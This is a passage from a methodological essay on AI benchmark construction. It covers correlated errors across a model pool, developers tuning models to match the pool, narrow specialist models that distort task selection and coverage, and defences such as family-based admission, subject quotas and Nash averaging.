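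Different models do make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. If a task author made the most common mistake when writing the answer key, most of the models that erred would match the faulty key.

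More attempts per model don't solve this problem. In the four datasets of *Shared Item-Level Error*, the correlation between errors was 0.73 to 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from two different models. Adding a different model therefore gives more independent evidence than another attempt by the same one, but the two models' errors are still far from independent. People's errors may be less correlated still. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per question were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

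### Resemblance by accident and by design

Most resemblance to the pool is probably accidental. Developers train on much of the same public text, release several models built on one base, and sometimes use *distillation*, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. A target can benefit from any of these even if its developer doesn't know about the pool.

A developer that knows the pool can also increase the resemblance on purpose. It can train the target on the pool models' answers or on previously admitted tasks, or test several versions of the target and submit the one whose successes best match the pool's. The filter gives the developer a reason to do this. In the example with admission rates of 80% and 20%, a ten-point improvement on the tasks that suit the pool raises the final score by eight points, while the same improvement on the other tasks raises it by only two.

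Such training isn't necessarily cheating, because the target may learn to solve more tasks. But the score is misleading as a measure of general ability, since the test mostly leaves out tasks the developer neglected. Copying the pool's mistakes is worse. If the pool admits the question about the numbers between 3 and 17 with 15 marked as the correct answer, a target trained on the pool's answers gets credit for wrongly counting both end points and learns nothing useful.

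None of the studies above tested how much a developer could gain by tuning a model to a baseline pool. Evaluators could look for such tuning by comparing successive versions of a target model on two sets of tasks, one admitted because the pool could solve them and one certified as solvable without the pool, such as Rana and Ivanov's production-planning tasks. Improvement on only the first set, especially after the pool's membership becomes public, would be reason to suspect tuning but not proof of it, because the two sets may also test different skills.

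### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to count model families instead of models. A task would then need solvers from two different families, so three models from the same family that all answer 15 could not admit the question by themselves. The filter would also reject some sound tasks, such as the equation with *u* and *v* if the three models that solved it came from one family.

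Bugaud tested a similar idea for combining answers, first combining them within each family and then holding a vote across families. On 2.5% of the questions in one dataset, the best single model was right but the majority was wrong. Ordinary weighted voting got none of these questions right, while voting by family got 26% right. A version that gave stronger families more weight raised overall accuracy by 0.49 points on that dataset but lowered it by 0.60 points on questions about text in images, where several families were weak. A filter that counts families would give a weak family as much influence as a strong one.

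Balancing also doesn't reduce resemblance between families. In Bugaud's study, the correlation between errors was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. In *SynthAVE*, it was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. These differences suggest that a new family adds some independence. In Kohli's panel, the difference was much smaller (about 0.44 and 0.39), and the judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93.

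Evaluators could instead choose pool models by measuring how much they differ. Tieman and Markou estimate how alike two models are by compressing their texts together, since texts that share patterns take up less space. This method doesn't require answer keys or access to the models' internals. But after they accounted for ability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between their measure and shared errors was only −0.22, so it is a weak guide to any particular pair. Vega-Barbas and colleagues found that changing a panel's members changed which model diverged most, so evaluators would have to repeat the measurement whenever they replaced a model.

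A narrower defence is to exclude a target and its relatives from the votes that decide its own tasks, so that they can't help to admit tasks that suit it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* similarly measures difficulty using only the models other than the one under study.

The drawback is that targets no longer take the same test. Suppose only A and B in the toy pool solve a task. The filter would admit it for most targets but not for a relative of A or B. Evaluators can compare two targets on the tasks that pass the filter when it counts only pool models unrelated to either target. But in a larger comparison, if every pool model is related to at least one target, the filter has no models left to count.

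Evaluators also have to decide which models count as relatives. The developer's name isn't enough, as the Google and Writer models show. Goel and colleagues found the same problem in grading, where nine judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Excluding the judge itself from the ranking therefore did not remove the bias. For admission votes, it would be better to measure similarity on a separate set of tasks with reliable answer keys and exclude any pool model whose similarity to the target exceeds a chosen limit. A low limit would leave few voters for strong targets, because strong models tend to resemble one another.

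Keeping the pool private makes it harder to deliberately tune a model to resemble it, but doesn't prevent accidental resemblance. The pool also becomes less secret over time, because people can gradually infer from the admitted tasks what it is good at. Outsiders can't check whether a private pool contains models related to the one being tested, so a trusted auditor would have to do it.

Rotating the pool reduces the benefit of imitating any one set of models. If two pools with opposite strengths alternated, the first target in the earlier table would score 68% in one round and 32% in the next, for an average of 50%. Rotation would have no effect if both pools had the same strengths, because the target would score 68% each time. All the targets have to take part in the same rounds for their scores to be comparable.

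The remaining defences measure the effect instead of preventing it. Evaluators can run the target models on every candidate task, including the rejected ones, and recalculate the scores as if a different pool had chosen the tasks. To simulate a different pool, they can reuse the original pool's attempts, for example by leaving out each model or model family in turn. But if the filter admits 20% of candidates, each target model must attempt five times as many tasks.

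A random sample of rejected tasks is cheaper, because the change in a target's score is also equal to

(1 − admission rate) × (score on admitted tasks − score on rejected tasks).

The first target in the table scores 68% on the admitted tasks and 32% on the rejected ones, which gives 0.5 × (68 − 32) = 18 points, as before. Sampling 100 of the rejected tasks would introduce an error of about 2 points in this estimate. Broken tasks among the rejects raise the estimate for every target, so evaluators should compare it between targets rather than treat all of it as bias.

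The results should include each target's score and rank under every alternative pool. If the three targets in the table score 68%, 50% and 32% with one pool and 32%, 50% and 68% with another, the ranking depends on the pool. If two targets with nearly equal scores swap ranks, the change may be noise, so the gap and its margin of error matter more than the rank alone. A lead that holds under every alternative is more convincing, but if all the pools consist of similar models, it may only reflect strengths those models share. At least one alternative should therefore use a constraint solver or human test-takers instead of models to select tasks.

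## Narrow specialists as task authors and as pool members

A single *narrow specialist* can also distort a test. This is a model that is much stronger in one small area than its general ability would suggest, such as a mediocre model that excels at organic chemistry. If it is in the baseline pool, it can get tasks admitted that no other model can solve. It can also distort the test as a task author, by filling it with sound questions from its area that the pool solves just often enough for them to be admitted.

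### A specialist in the pool

A specialist in the pool has this power only if the filter accepts tasks that only one model solves. Suppose, for illustration, that the specialist solves a chemistry task in 95% of attempts and the four other models in the pool each solve it in 1%. If the filter gave each model eight attempts and required at least two models to succeed at least twice each, it would admit the task only about 1% of the time.

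*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that develops models and tasks together and counts a task as solvable if a single model solves it.

1. The system creates new models by blending the weights of existing ones and adding small random changes.
2. Each new model attempts the current tasks. The system keeps the best model, along with others whose pattern of successes differs most from that of better models.
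3. At intervals, a larger model writes new tasks. It makes an earlier task harder or easier, depending on how many models solved it, or writes a variation.
4. A judge model compares each new task with the three most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it adds too little. The task writer then attempts its own task and corrects any faults it finds.
5. The system drops tasks that no model solved.

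One model's success is enough to keep a task. Specialists did emerge. One of the eight final models correctly answered chemistry questions in an existing test that none of the others solved. Human reviewers judged 97.8% of a sample of 47 generated tasks correct, but this is weak evidence about the single-solver rule because the task writer had already checked its own work. The task writer also wasn't one of the competing models, so it had no specialty of its own to favor.

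When an adaptive evaluation rewards the generator for tasks the target fails, a chemistry specialist in the pool also pushes the generator towards chemistry, because the specialist can solve chemistry tasks that the target can't. Requiring a second pool model to solve each task removes this incentive, unless the pool contains another chemistry specialist. The same requirement also removes the incentive to write tasks that suit one pool model's habits.

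### A specialist that writes tasks

Requiring a second solver doesn't stop a specialist author, because other models can solve its tasks some of the time. As an invented example, suppose ten models write 30 tasks each, for a total of 300. Every model scores 60% on ordinary tasks. On chemistry tasks, the specialist scores 95% and the others 40%. If the specialist writes only chemistry tasks and nobody else writes any, the total scores are

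- specialist: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 95 = 63.5%
- others: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58%.

If two more models from the specialist's developer also write only chemistry tasks, the number of chemistry tasks rises to 90. The specialist's score rises to 70.5% and the unrelated models' scores fall to 54%. The gap between them is 55 points times the share of chemistry tasks, so it triples from 5.5 to 16.5 points.

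Every chemistry task can pass the filter. If each of five pool models solves a task 40% of the time and gets eight attempts, the chance that at least two of them succeed at least twice is 99.9%. A difficulty ceiling can increase the share of chemistry tasks. A ceiling of four solvers would reject 57% of the chemistry tasks but 96% of ordinary tasks that the pool solves 60% of the time. More than half of the remaining tasks would then be chemistry. Real ordinary tasks vary in difficulty, so the effect would be smaller, but a ceiling generally favours areas where the pool does poorly.

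The strategy requires tasks that the other models solve inconsistently. If they always solved the same 40% of the chemistry tasks and never the rest, the filter would admit only that 40%, and the specialist would have no advantage.

### Sound tasks in the wrong proportions

These chemistry tasks have correct answer keys, and the specialist succeeds on them because it is better at chemistry. The problem is the test's *task coverage*, meaning which subjects and skills it includes and in what proportions. If chemistry made up 2% of the intended use, the specialist should lead by 1.1 points. The filter checks one task at a time, so it can't detect that the test as a whole has too much chemistry.

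Ignoring each author's own tasks when calculating its score doesn't work well as a remedy. Even a single specialist author would still lead by 60% to 57.8%, because the other models still have to attempt its chemistry tasks. With three allied authors, the remedy removes only a small part of the gap.

| Tasks that count | Specialist | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 70.5% | 54% |
| All except the model's own | 67.8% | 53.3% |
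| All except those from the model's developer | 60% | 53.3% |
| Only those from developers of neither model | 60% | 60% |

When each model skips only its own tasks, the specialist still benefits from 60 chemistry tasks written by other models from its developer. Skipping all of its developer's tasks removes that benefit, but the unrelated model still loses points on all 90 of them. A fair comparison has to drop both developers' tasks for both models. Dropping these tasks requires knowing which models share a developer, and here it also removes all evidence of the specialist's real strength.

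### Repeated tasks and Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how repeating a single task can reverse a ranking. In its example, three models take three tests.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Near-copy of task 3 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 88 |

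Model C moves from last place to first because the test now counts its best skill twice. Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which derives the task weights from a two-player game.

1. One player chooses a mixture of models and tries to get a high average score. The other chooses a mixture of tasks and tries to keep the score low.
2. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly.
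3. A model's rating is its average score under the equilibrium task weights.

In the example, about 70% of the weight goes to task 1 and 30% to task 3. A and C tie at 85.06, and B gets 85. The near-copy gets no weight, so adding it to the test doesn't change the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that exact copies never change the ratings.

But a niche task is not a copy of an ordinary one. The table below applies the method to the 300-task example and two variations. In all three, the other models score 60% on ordinary tasks and 40% on chemistry tasks. The plain averages assume 30 chemistry tasks, while the Nash ratings are the same with one chemistry task as with 90.

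| Specialist on ordinary tasks | Specialist on chemistry | Plain average, specialist and others | Nash weight of chemistry | Nash rating, specialist and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 63.5 and 58 | 0% | 60 and 60 |
| 50% | 95% | 54.5 and 58 | 15% | 56.9 and 56.9 |
| 60% | 55% | 59.5 and 58 | 100% | 55 and 40 |

In the original example, Nash averaging removes the specialist's advantage completely. Chemistry gets no weight because the task player minimizes scores and the specialist scores well on chemistry. A specialist that is weaker elsewhere rises from below the others to a tie for first. If chemistry is slightly harder for the specialist than ordinary tasks, all the weight goes to chemistry and the specialist wins by 15 points. A specialist author would then need only one chemistry task instead of 90. Nash averaging therefore protects against repeated tasks, but it can make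 a distinct niche more valuable.

Similar behaviour occurs with real data. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, applied Nash averaging to AgentBench, which tests language models in eight environments. The method put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only environment where GPT-4 did not come first, and 13.5% on household tasks. GPT-4 therefore tied with GPT-3.5-turbo, although every voting method the researchers tried ranked GPT-4 first.

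The weights also depend heavily on which models take part. For eight programs that play Atari video games, Nash averaging used only four of the 54 games. When Lanctot and colleagues added human scores and a player that moves at random, Nash averaging again used four games, but only one was from the original four.

Balduzzi and colleagues had earlier used the method to argue that the Atari collection was unbalanced. Human players tied for first among 20 competitors, which they took as a sign that the collection had too many games that suit current programs. They acknowledged that the method takes control of the weights away from the user, who may have good reasons to want different ones.

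The newer method in *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the niche even more influence. It is meant to stop people from inflating a model's rating by submitting many similar prompts that suit it. In its game, two players choose models, and a third chooses tasks and earns more the further apart the two models' scores are. As in Nash averaging, copies don't affect the result. But in the 300-task example, only the chemistry tasks separate the models, and the specialist never does worse than the others. By the paper's definition, the specialist's rating is 55 points higher than the others', even if there is only one chemistry task.

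Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the models, and to let the evaluator decide how much each vote counts. Equal votes wouldn't solve the problem, because the models in the example tie on ordinary tasks, so the chemistry tasks would decide the result. The evaluator's control over the weights is the more useful part of the proposal, because only the evaluator knows what the test is for.

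### What the defences achieve

The table shows how much of the specialist's 16.5-point lead remains under each of several simple defences, assuming that ordinary tasks replace any chemistry tasks a defence removes.

| Defence | Chemistry tasks left | Specialist's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from two different families | 90 | 16.5 points |
| At most 30 tasks per author | 90 | 16.5 points |
| Removal of near-duplicates, if all 90 tasks differ | 90 | 16.5 points |
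| At most 30 tasks per developer | 30 | 5.5 points |
| Quota of 5% for chemistry | 15 | 2.8 points |

Requiring solvers from different families prevents a single specialist in the pool from certifying tasks on its own. It doesn't exclude tasks written by a specialist author, because models from any family can solve those tasks often enough to meet the requirement.

Removing near-duplicates helps if an author keeps rewording one question, but each question has to be compared with those from all authors. SKATE, which rewarded authors for finding many niches, compared a question only with the same author's earlier ones, so allied authors could have submitted versions of one another's questions. Gould and colleagues also acknowledge that their similarity threshold does not guarantee diversity. For example, ninety different problems in organic chemistry could pass any reasonable check for duplicates.

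Evaluators could instead merge tasks on which the models have the same pass rates, even if the wording differs. In the example, this would merge the 90 chemistry tasks into one task and the 210 ordinary tasks into another. Chemistry would then make up half of the test, and the specialist would lead by 77.5% to 50%.

A limit per developer works better, but it has to be strict. Keeping the lead below two points would mean accepting at most 10 of the 300 tasks from each developer, so the test would need 30 developers or a neutral source of tasks. The limit fails if developers hide their connections or if several independent developers have specialists in the same area.

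Subject quotas limit how much of the test a specialist's niche can fill, regardless of who writes the tasks. They should apply to admitted tasks, not candidates, because the filter may reject more tasks in some subjects than in others. But a niche can be narrower than a subject. If the specialist is good at only one type of reaction, its developer could fill the whole chemistry quota with tasks about that type. A niche can also span several subjects, as when questions about physics, finance and history all depend on the same unusual calculation. Quotas therefore need to cover the skills a task requires as well as its topic.

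Combining subject quotas with a cap on how many places each developer can fill is more effective. If chemistry gets 15 places and each developer can fill at most five of them, the specialist's developer can add less than one point to its lead. Evaluators should set the quotas before anyone writes tasks, based on the intended use, so that authors can't influence them.

Separate scores for each area show where the specialist's lead comes from. Readers would see that the models tie at 60% on ordinary tasks and that the specialist leads by 95% to 40% in chemistry, and could weight the areas themselves. But scores are imprecise in areas with few tasks. With 30 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 55-point lead would be clear but a 10-point lead would not.

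### When specialist tasks are worth keeping

All these defences assume the aim is to rank models by general ability. Someone choosing a model for a chemistry laboratory would want to know about the specialist, and an overall ranking can hide such strengths. In SKATE, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked below Claude Sonnet 3.5 but always correctly answered one question that Sonnet 3.5 always got wrong.

Marris and colleagues found a larger example in LiveBench, a collection of 18 kinds of task. Their method tied four models for first, each with its own strengths, such as writing code or summarizing. They argue that ranking models with different strengths requires further assumptions about which strengths matter. For such models, a table of strengths is more informative than a single ranking.

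Specialists can also be valuable as a group. Dai and colleagues measure Coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Coverage rises whenever a specialist solves something the others can't, even if its average score is low. Groups of eight small models had on average 10.2% better Coverage than one much larger model from the same family, and 3.0% better than GPT-4o.

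But Coverage overstates what such a group can do in practice, because it assumes that someone knows which answer is right. When the researchers had to select one answer from each group, the groups did slightly worse than the larger model and 7.2% worse than GPT-4o. Part of the gain in Coverage also comes from having eight chances to answer. When one ordinary small model answered eight times, its Coverage was only 2.0% lower than that of the eight different models.

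To map models' abilities, evaluators can accept a task that only one model solves if a program or an expert confirms the answer. They should leave such tasks out of the overall score and test the specialist again on new tasks from the same area. They also need to search equally hard for every model's strengths, or the map will mostly show the specialties of the models that write the tasks.
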